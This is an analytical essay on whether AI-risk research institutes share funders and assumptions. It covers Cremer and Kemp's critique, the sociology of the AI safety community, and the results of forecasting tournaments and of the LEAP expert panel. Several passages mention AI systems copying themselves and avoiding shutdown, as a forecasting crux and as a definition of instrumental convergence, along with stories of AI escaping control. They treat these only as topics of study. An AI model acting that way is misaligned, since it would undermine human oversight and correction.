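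MIRI and Epoch AI now both benefit from Moskovitz's fortune. MIRI wants AI development to stop, while Epoch AI recommends no policies, works for AI companies and says its staff are split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world. Sharing a donor hasn't led them to the same conclusion. They could still share an assumption that neither thinks to question, for instance about what kind of AI progress matters most.

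The institutes' errors on AI questions that have already resolved, the closest substitute for a measured ρ, could also show whether a shared donor matters. Ten institutes form 45 pairs. If seven institutes had the same main donor, 21 pairs would share it and 24 would not, and researchers could compare the errors in the two sets. But institutes with a common donor usually also share staff, training and reading. METR would be especially useful because its donors differ from most institutes' while its people come from the same places, but one such institute is not enough to separate the effect of money from the effect of training.

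## What interviews and critics say the institutes take for granted

Financial accounts and staff lists can show that two institutes share a donor, but not which assumptions they share. Researchers have looked for those assumptions by interviewing people in the field and studying how newcomers join it, and some of the institutes' own staff have published criticisms. Many of these researchers and staff had already taken a side when they wrote.

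### One community and its habits

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying how ideas about AI safety spread. According to Princeton CITP, the university centre that hosted a talk on the work, they concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with common values and common ways of deciding what is true. Their paper, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), describes four activities that sustain it:

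- online community-building, through career advice and web forums;
- forecasting the future of AI;
- research papers on AI safety;
- competitions with prizes.

These activities could give people at separate institutes the same assumptions without anyone enforcing them. A student might take career advice from 80,000 Hours, read the recommended books, discuss them on a forum and enter a competition. By the time she applies to an institute, she may know the same arguments as her interviewer, and people who find the ideas implausible will tend to have dropped out. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, Ahmed says the usual reading includes *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and the books of William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. Most recruits had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics or physics, and some philosophy.

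Ahmed's team started from the grants of the FTX Future Fund, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and also looked at 80,000 Hours. Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist, so his grants were useful for tracing the movement's influence, but they were a poor measure of it because researchers with no link to the movement were less likely to turn up. Some grantees did not belong to the movement, though. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had treated the money as an ordinary grant that freed them from teaching for a term.

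Ahmed also interviewed people in the field and found most of them earnest. Not all were effective altruists or longtermists, and some people she had met wore the movement's branded clothing but said they just liked the community. This fits Becker's idea of a school of activity, whose members work together without necessarily thinking alike.

The paper appeared in a journal issue whose editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, had looked for work about power in AI that was struggling to get published. They told Hendrix that the issue's contributors reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf thought earlier reviewers had been unwilling to see computer scientists criticised. But some of those reviewers had complained that the papers generalised too much about people, and fellow critics may have been less inclined to raise that objection. Ahmed's team also did not study other communities in depth.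 Many small fields have favourite books, forums and prizes, so only a comparison could show whether AI safety is unusually closed.

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology conference paper by another group of researchers, draws the boundaries differently. It places AI safety in a space between fields, where people with mixed credentials connect universities and companies.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for signs of outside checking in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their own limitations. With only ten papers sampled, the true share of alignment papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The test is also harsh, because a paper can seldom cite its own replication, which normally comes later.

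### How much insiders and outsiders disagree

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what the field should do. The interviewees opposed the field's standard views more than the interviewer expected. When asked about the community's mistakes, they raised some of the same points as outside critics: insularity, too much reliance on theoretical arguments, and a lack of independent thought. They also mentioned neglect of policy and misguided campaigning for a pause, which suggests they wanted different things from the field.

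So the charge that everyone thinks alike is too simple. But the sample was only 17 people and included no one from certain key organisations. An interviewer who knows the field well may also fail to ask about assumptions they share with the interviewee.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers a broader group of 111 AI experts. They fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

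The experts' lack of worry is weak evidence against the field's arguments, because many of them had never heard of instrumental convergence, a central one. However, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If both percentages cover everyone surveyed, at least 57% agreed without having heard of instrumental convergence, so concern about catastrophe can't depend entirely on the community's theory.

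### Cremer and Kemp's argument

The most detailed criticism came from inside the institutes. Carla Zoe Cremer was at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER when they released *Democratising Risk* in 2021. It covers existential risks in general and uses AI as a leading example. The argument has five steps:

1. A "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. It combines transhumanism and total utilitarianism, the values behind the field's first wave, with a strong longtermism on which the far future can outweigh almost everything else.
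2. Few people hold these values.
3. The field's definitions of existential risk contain them.
4. The field's methods for ranking risks and remedies inherit them.
5. The field could therefore misjudge risks and recommend dangerous remedies, so it should bring in other outlooks and let the public judge its proposals.

Cremer and Kemp point to the field's best-known books and to citation counts as evidence of dominance. In May 2021 two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations in total, while a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues, which proposed a different framework, had 24. They call this comparison imperfect, and it is, because Bostrom's papers had been out for about 19 and 8 years and the 2018 paper for only about three. Bostrom's papers still averaged roughly five times as many citations per year.

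Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that no such approach existed. Cremer and Kemp describe it as an ideal type that individual authors match only in part, which makes their claim hard to refute. A researcher who rejects transhumanism but accepts longtermism could be counted as evidence for or against it. Beard and Torres's estimate that longtermist effective altruists may have been a significant majority gives the claim some support, at least up to 2020.

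The evidence that few people hold these values is indirect. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey measured what the institutes' staff believed. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they think it is risky for a whole field to rely on one.

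One reply is that people with a minority view may reasonably specialise. Longtermists care far more than most people about extinction, so we should expect them to study it while people with other values concentrate on other problems. Each group then has the most influence on the problems it cares about most. This works less well if the specialists recommend something that affects everyone, such as worldwide surveillance. Defenders answer that governments would consult many other groups before adopting such a policy.

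The third step matters most for comparing estimates. Bostrom's definition counts a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe, even if people live well for a billion years. Ord's definition refers only to the destruction of humanity's potential, and he proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can list the threats to a potential that is still undefined. They concede that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, so the problem mostly concerns futures in which people survive.

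Institutes with different definitions can therefore publish different figures without disagreeing about any fact. Shared values can also make institutes' estimates agree, by leading them to count the same outcomes. But values don't change the chance of extinction, so this step casts more doubt on estimates of "existential catastrophe" than on estimates of deaths.

Cremer and Kemp criticize the field for looking for single hazards that could kill everyone. AI then ranks high partly because someone can tell a complete story about it, even though the evidence is thinner than for climate change. They also think the field treats new technology as unstoppable. They cite a 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war as a counterexample, since it seems to have curtailed research. Controlling AI would probably be harder because companies expect to make a lot of money from it.

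Cremer and Kemp's main example of a dangerous remedy is a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considers fitting everyone with a device that records them continuously, so that police could stop anyone about to use a civilisation-ending technology. Some readers take this as a thought experiment. Cremer and Kemp reply that the paper appeared in a policy journal with a list of policy implications.

They support their remedy with Lu Hong and Scott Page's work on diverse groups of problem-solvers, and claim that gains from diversity outweigh gains from individual accuracy. That claim is too strong as a general rule, as Page's own identity for crowd errors shows.

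Readers of the post announcing the paper also said that the paper tried to cover too much and often asserted its case instead of arguing for it. One asked how a democratic process would give future people a say.

### Reported pressure on critics

In that post, Cremer and Kemp described what happened before publication. This is their own testimony, and they didn't name the people involved.

Cremer and Kemp wrote that the published text was version 28 and that more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics. Many reviewers were helpful, they wrote, but others told them that the field welcomed criticism and then tried to stop them from publishing. Senior scholars said privately that people who criticised leading figures could lose funding from Open Philanthropy and similar sources. Cremer and Kemp said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors, and that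 people who agreed with them had asked not to be named.

Several funders replied publicly. MacAskill offered to fund or help people who wanted to write in-depth criticism of effective altruism or longtermism. One commenter wrote that whoever had given the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of another fund said it was interested in supporting critiques. A reader asked what trying to prevent publication had involved and whether anyone had actually threatened to withdraw money. Cremer and Kemp had already written that they didn't know whether the fears were justified.

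Both sides could be telling the truth. Researchers will censor themselves if they believe funders punish criticism, even if no funder would. Hill and Stein found that scientists greatly overestimate what they lose by coming second in a race, and researchers may likewise overestimate what they would lose by offending a donor. Public assurances from funders take little effort and could help, but a researcher whose next contract depends on one donor may not want to test them.

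One published paper can't show how common such pressure is. It could be more common than this case suggests, because we wouldn't see the papers that authors abandoned. However, two authors at leading institutes did publish, and Beard and Hobson reprinted the paper in their 2024 anthology, so the field punished dissent less effectively than a closed one would have.

### The case for hedging between methods

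FHI and CSER held a joint workshop in May 2023 on different ways of studying existential risk. Some participants then wrote the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. It says that the evidence is too sparse to make a decisive case for any one approach, so researchers should "hedge our bets" by starting from several different assumptions. This advice is close to Kitcher's argument that a research community should divide its work among rival theories when they are about equally likely.

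The signatories' other reasons are that disagreement can lead to ideas no individual would have had, that broad coalitions have more political influence, and that nobody can be certain which ethical theory is right. They want more work from political science, anthropology, archaeology and peace studies, and want decisions about support to be shared across the community instead of made by a few funders. They accept that this would cause more conflict and make it harder to agree quickly on priorities.

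Gideon Futerman of Oxford was the statement's principal author. Its 18 signatories included Sandberg of FHI, SJ Beard and Paul Ingram of CSER, David Thorstad of the Global Priorities Institute, and Paul Edwards, who directed an existential risk programme at Stanford. Nobody signed as a member of MIRI, CHAI, METR or an AI company, and only two listed AI in their job titles. The statement is therefore good evidence that scholars of existential risk wanted more variety, but it provides little evidence about the technical institutes.

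One commenter asked for a list of which approaches deserved more attention and which didn't. The request is fair, because backing several approaches is a hedge only if they fail for different reasons. An anthropologist and a computer scientist who accept the same account of how AI will escape control add less variety than their job titles suggest. Another commenter suspected that the signatories wanted only the kinds of diversity that the political left prefers. Supporters of the statement rejected this and pointed to the range of people who had signed.

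A third commenter described disagreement within CSER. Outsiders associate the centre with one activist outlook, but its staff regularly reject that outlook as a majority position when they meet as a full group. Vocal dissenters attract attention, which makes quieter ones harder to hear. Counting CSER as a single alternative to the dominant approach would therefore hide several others within it.

In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) applied the field's own methods to the field itself. They used ParEvo, an exercise in which participants continue one another's stories about the future, so that some storylines branch and others die out. The participants then evaluated the stories, whose themes included conflict and reconciliation within the field. Beard and colleagues concluded that the community needed ways to resolve conflicts, more planning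 for how its research might affect the risks themselves, and a clearer idea of how to tell whether it was making progress. Such stories can reveal what people in a field worry about, but not which worries are justified.

Several of these criticisms come from the same few people. Kemp co-wrote both *Democratising Risk* and the paper on the exercise. Beard led the exercise, signed the statement, co-edited the anthology that reprinted *Democratising Risk*, and wrote the history of the field's three waves with Émile Torres. Torres and Ahmed's team published in the same journal issue, whose authors reviewed one another. By the standard applied to the institutes, this evidence has fewer independent sources than the number of publications suggests.

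### Checking the alleged blind spots

Critics name several blind spots that the institutes may share. If even one institute has already worked on a subject, it is not, strictly speaking, a blind spot they all share.

**Gradual and compound disasters.** Many well-known stories about AI catastrophe involve one system that takes control. Harm could also build up through many small changes, or AI could make another disaster worse. Cremer and Kemp give an example from climate engineering in which spraying and a war would together do more harm than either alone. If people were cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and a war stopped the spraying, the planet would warm rapidly.

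**Vulnerability.** The chance of a catastrophe can be written as

P(catastrophe) = P(hazard) × P(catastrophe | hazard)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system disables electricity grids across a continent, and a 20% chance that the blackout would then cause mass deaths. The overall risk is 2%. Making the AI system half as likely to fail would cut the risk to 1%, and so would making hospitals and water supplies half as likely to collapse. Roytburg and Miller trace the technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems that all concern how likely an AI system is to fail: harmful side effects, systems that exploit flaws in their reward, supervision of work that is hard to check, safe exploration, and unfamiliar conditions.

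**Political causes.** Cremer and Kemp argue that the field spends more effort on making dangerous technology safe than on asking who builds it and why. Ahmed told Overthink that the community accepts that companies will keep spreading AI and rarely considers where people could do without it.

The table lists work by people in the field on these subjects and three others that Cremer and Kemp raise.

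| Alleged omission | Work on it | What the work leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disasters | Bostrom at FHI, 2019 | He discussed small harms by many individuals, not AI in particular |
| Compound disasters and vulnerability | Avin and colleagues at CSER, and Liu and colleagues, 2018; three FHI researchers on response and resilience, 2020 | These are general frameworks, and few researchers had applied the 2018 ones by 2021 |
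| Political causes | FHI's governance team, which became GovAI in 2021 | Critics want more on companies' incentives and on avoiding unnecessary uses of AI |
| Stopping a technology | The Future of Life Institute and MIRI, 2023 | Both campaigns came after the criticism |
| Harmful remedies | Cremer and Kemp at FHI and CSER, 2021 | The field still lacks an agreed way to compare a remedy's harm with its benefit |
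| What the public wants from the far future | Surveys by Schubert and colleagues, before 2021 | The answers depended heavily on how the questions were framed |

On this evidence, the first three were not shared blind spots when Cremer and Kemp wrote, because someone at an institute had already worked on them. Gradual AI disasters have since become a recognised subject. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites an article that distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk from AI.

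The stronger criticism is that the other institutes made little use of this work. If CSER publishes a framework for studying vulnerability and researchers elsewhere still estimate only hazards, the field does not benefit from it. That would be a sign of fragmentation, and another institute working on vulnerability would not fix it. The institutes that estimate AI risk would have to include vulnerability in their estimates or explain why they leave it out.

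Stopping AI development is the most plausible example of an option that the institutes really did overlook and later took up. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* criticised researchers in 2021 for dismissing it, and within about two years two institutes were campaigning for a pause or a halt. The paper may have had little to do with this change, since MIRI had already become more pessimistic by 2020 and AI had improved rapidly in the meantime.

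The table can show only omissions that somebody has noticed, so it leaves out any assumption that the institutes share with their critics. Not every assumption the institutes share is a mistake. They have long assumed that human-level AI could arrive within decades. Many outsiders dismissed this as hype, but forecasters have often underestimated AI progress.

### What the definition of AI safety leaves out

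Some work is missing from the field because researchers call it something else. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. They argue that many researchers and organisations depart from this definition by describing the field's goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, and that a growing number do so by treating the field as a branch of safety engineering.

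Suppose a government's AI system wrongly cuts off thousands of people's benefits. Research on preventing this counts as AI safety under the simple definition but not under the catastrophic one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the simple definition because it connects the field's traditional topics with bias, misinformation and privacy, and because using it means judging each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

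A research agenda can be narrow on purpose. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a technical agenda, openly sets aside many social issues and safety problems that don't threaten humanity's existence. It reports no known earlier technical agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length, so its subject was neglected. It also expects many of its principles to have counterparts in present-day safety and ethics, on which researchers in both areas could work together.

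The definition matters more when companies adopt it. AI developers publish frameworks that commit them to act when a model becomes dangerous in specified ways. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper about anti-Black racism and AI, objects that companies design these frameworks internally, without public deliberation, and that the harms the paper discusses never trigger action. It also cites Timnit Gebru and Torres's argument that the field's ideas descend partly from eugenics. An idea's origin may help explain which harms researchers thought to include, but it can't settle whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

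AlgorithmWatch, a critic that concentrates on AI's present and near-term effects, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making human-level AI the sole focus. Groups like this could usefully check the institutes' work, because they have different priorities but still accept that long-term risks are worth studying. An institute is less likely to ask them if AI safety is defined in a way that excludes their work.

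## What forecasting studies show

Critics can name assumptions that the institutes share, but they can't say how much those assumptions change anyone's estimate of the risk. Forecasting researchers have tried to find out by asking people from different communities the same questions, encouraging them to debate one another, and comparing some of their answers with what happened later.

### The 2022 tournament

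From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts in subjects such as AI, biological weapons and nuclear war. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they paid bonuses for persuasive written reasons and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

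The table gives each group's median chance that AI will cause human extinction by a given year.

| By | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. This may partly reflect how the tournament worked. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. One participant remembered a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, whose feedback often took more than a week to arrive. Where participants barely argued, their unchanged views don't show that argument is useless.

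The experts were also not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks too, which suggests that their general sense of the world's danger influenced all three estimates. If institutes attract people with the same outlook, the institutes' estimates could all be too high or too low for a reason unrelated to AI.

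Individual estimates varied enormously around the median in each group. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Most of the 29 AI experts gave figures between 0.1% and near certainty. Some of this spread may have arisen because very small probabilities are hard to express. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave a median of 1 in 30 million. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants would be less affected by how the question was asked, but the tournament didn't test this.

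### What divided sceptics from worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that gave participants more time and better contact with each other. Over eight weeks, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI read, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

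Sceptical and concerned participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's drop was partly due to outside events, since three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

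Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The project is more useful for showing what the disagreement was about. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement wasn't a misunderstanding. Both sides also expected very capable AI, giving about a 90% chance that it would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being.

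Participants disagreed most about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two sides also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

These differences reflected two ways of thinking about the future. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived and were readier to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. If an institute hires people who find such arguments convincing, its staff may agree about AI risk because they already agreed about what counts as a good argument.

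The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

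In one of their illustrations, a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would raise her estimate to 3.37% and a no would lower it to 0.41%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two figures average 1%; if they didn't, she would already have reason to change her estimate. A yes would more than triple her estimate but still leave it over 21 percentage points below that of a colleague at 25%. The 5% figure therefore makes sceptics look more stubborn than they are, because it is based on percentage points, and tripling a small estimate adds few of them.

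Many of the questions that mattered most to one side mattered less to the other. Concerned participants wanted to know how alignment research would go, while sceptics wanted to know whether AI systems would seek power harmfully or help develop lethal technologies. Whether their peers would change their minds mattered a great deal to both sides. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was probably because a trusted peer's change of mind suggests new evidence, though it could also reflect pressure to conform. In either case, people in the same circle would tend to revise their estimates together.

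The two sides read each other's arguments and agreed on tests in advance, so their disagreement wasn't fragmentation in the sense used here. They were still about 20 percentage points apart at the end.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the 38 questions were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

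| Test | What AI had to do | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve problems from mathematics competitions | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Reach gold-medal level by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress on the four tests, but the experts came closer. On each test, the experts' probability was two to four times the superforecasters'. Multiplying each group's probabilities across the four tests gives a ratio of about 65, which overstates the experts' advantage because the same improvement in language models helped AI on all four. A fair comparison lies somewhere between these figures.

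The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. AI experts may have understood AI better, or specialists may usually expect a lot from their own subject, which would have made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate technology.

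Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation compared with individuals, so some of their errors must have differed from person to person and cancelled out. The median couldn't correct the underestimate of AI, because most participants shared it.

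The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. It found almost no correlation between the two, so accurate forecasters were about as worried about 2100 as inaccurate ones. This is a weak test, because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

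### A larger panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Experts from these different professions gave similar forecasts in the first three waves. Of 408 comparisons between professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would have produced about 20.

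Individual experts disagreed widely, though, and their professions don't seem to explain the differences. When asked how likely AI was to substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, a quarter of the experts said at least 81% and another quarter said 30% or less.

The first report misdescribed one of its results. It said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the institute had asked what share of panellists would say, in December 2030, that this scenario came closest to reality. The two can differ greatly. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario should answer 23%, even if she thinks it has no chance of being the most popular choice. Readers pointed out the mistake on a web forum in November 2025, one of them published a full explanation, and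 the institute corrected its wording. Plurality should produce this kind of outside check, although this one came from individual readers and not from a rival institute.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a wave of forecasts that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the next wave, which dealt with catastrophe and ended on 10 June.

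| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI complete 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time? | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| How long a task will it manage at that success rate by the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| How likely is an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage? | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The hours are how long a human expert would need for the task. Superforecasters, who had expected less of AI than experts did in 2022, now expected slightly more. The same was true of AGI, which the panel defined as affordable AI that beats 90% of professionals at most of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation. Both groups gave a median chance of 80% that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.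 On the same assumption, a typical expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. This range reflects individual uncertainty, not disagreement among experts. Allowing for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century would move the experts' median to roughly 2057.

Panellists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in mid-2025 and again nine months later. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them fell by about half. Events seem to have brought the groups closer on AI's importance, after argument in the earlier studies had hardly reduced their disagreement about risk. However, it is easier to learn about AI's importance from the news than about its risk.

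The institute asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress was slow up to 2030, the median expert put the chance of this at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress was rapid, the figures were 5% and 10%.

These answers help estimate how much of the disagreement about risk comes from disagreement about speed. If two people accepted the panel's figures, but one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress, their risk estimates would differ by a factor of five. That could explain most of the tournament's eightfold gap. But the sceptics and the concerned group ended about 170-fold apart, and on a logarithmic scale a factor of five covers only about a third of that. This comparison is rough because the studies defined disaster differently, but it fits Rosenberg and colleagues' finding that their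 participants disagreed about much besides speed.

### Nearly everyone expected slower progress

Forecasters as a group have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and is a LEAP panellist, so some of the forecasts he scored were his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected a lower score. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

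The panel's forecast of about three hours for software tasks came true while the survey was still open, when METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

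People who work on AI full time made the same mistake. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra judged her prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 12-hour estimate was very imprecise (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because few tasks were long enough to test the newest models.

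Superforecasters, professors, METR staff and the public made errors in the same direction, even though they don't all share a funder or a training programme. This is probably because they all had the same history of slower progress to extrapolate from. Todd says he wasn't sure in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge, but if many other forecasters did the same, averaging their forecasts would have produced the same error.

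A few forecasters erred in the other direction. Todd found that AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes humans within about three years, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. An average of these forecasts and the panel's would probably have been more accurate than the panel's alone. An outlier can improve an average by being wrong in a different direction, so institutes can lose accuracy if they ignore forecasts that look extreme.

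Forecasters' underestimates were mostly about what AI can do. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one. Underestimating AI's abilities also doesn't mean that everyone has underestimated the risk of catastrophe, although by the LEAP experts' figures, faster progress makes catastrophe more likely.

### One report behind many revisions

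In November 2026, several forecasters brought their dates forward within about two weeks. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, made one of the largest changes. In August, its most bullish author had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. A company would rather use such a system with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot.

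They used six methods, which might look like six separate estimates.

| Method | What it mainly relies on | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | The recent, faster pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up from using AI | Staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does | A graph published by Anthropic | Late 2027 |
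| Relate the speed-up to AI's general capability | Staff's own reports and a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of AI improving AI | The assumption that better software alone can cause runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their main model that match METR's estimate | METR's report on Anthropic | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but they are based on overlapping evidence. Lifland and colleagues say they were influenced most by METR's report, which estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. Most of the other methods draw on the same recent speed-up or on people's impressions of it. If Anthropic's progress is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several methods will give dates that are too early.

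METR's main estimate is also uncertain. It was 1.9 times the earlier speed, but ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. Other forecasters can't fully check it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the public version leaves out the evidence that computing power alone doesn't explain the speed-up.

Many others reacted to the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists prominent reactions, including those of the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano. Mowshowitz thinks some people overreacted, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that they should have changed their views months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing. His disagreement with Lifland and colleagues shows that people can interpret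 one report independently, although an error in the report would affect all their interpretations.

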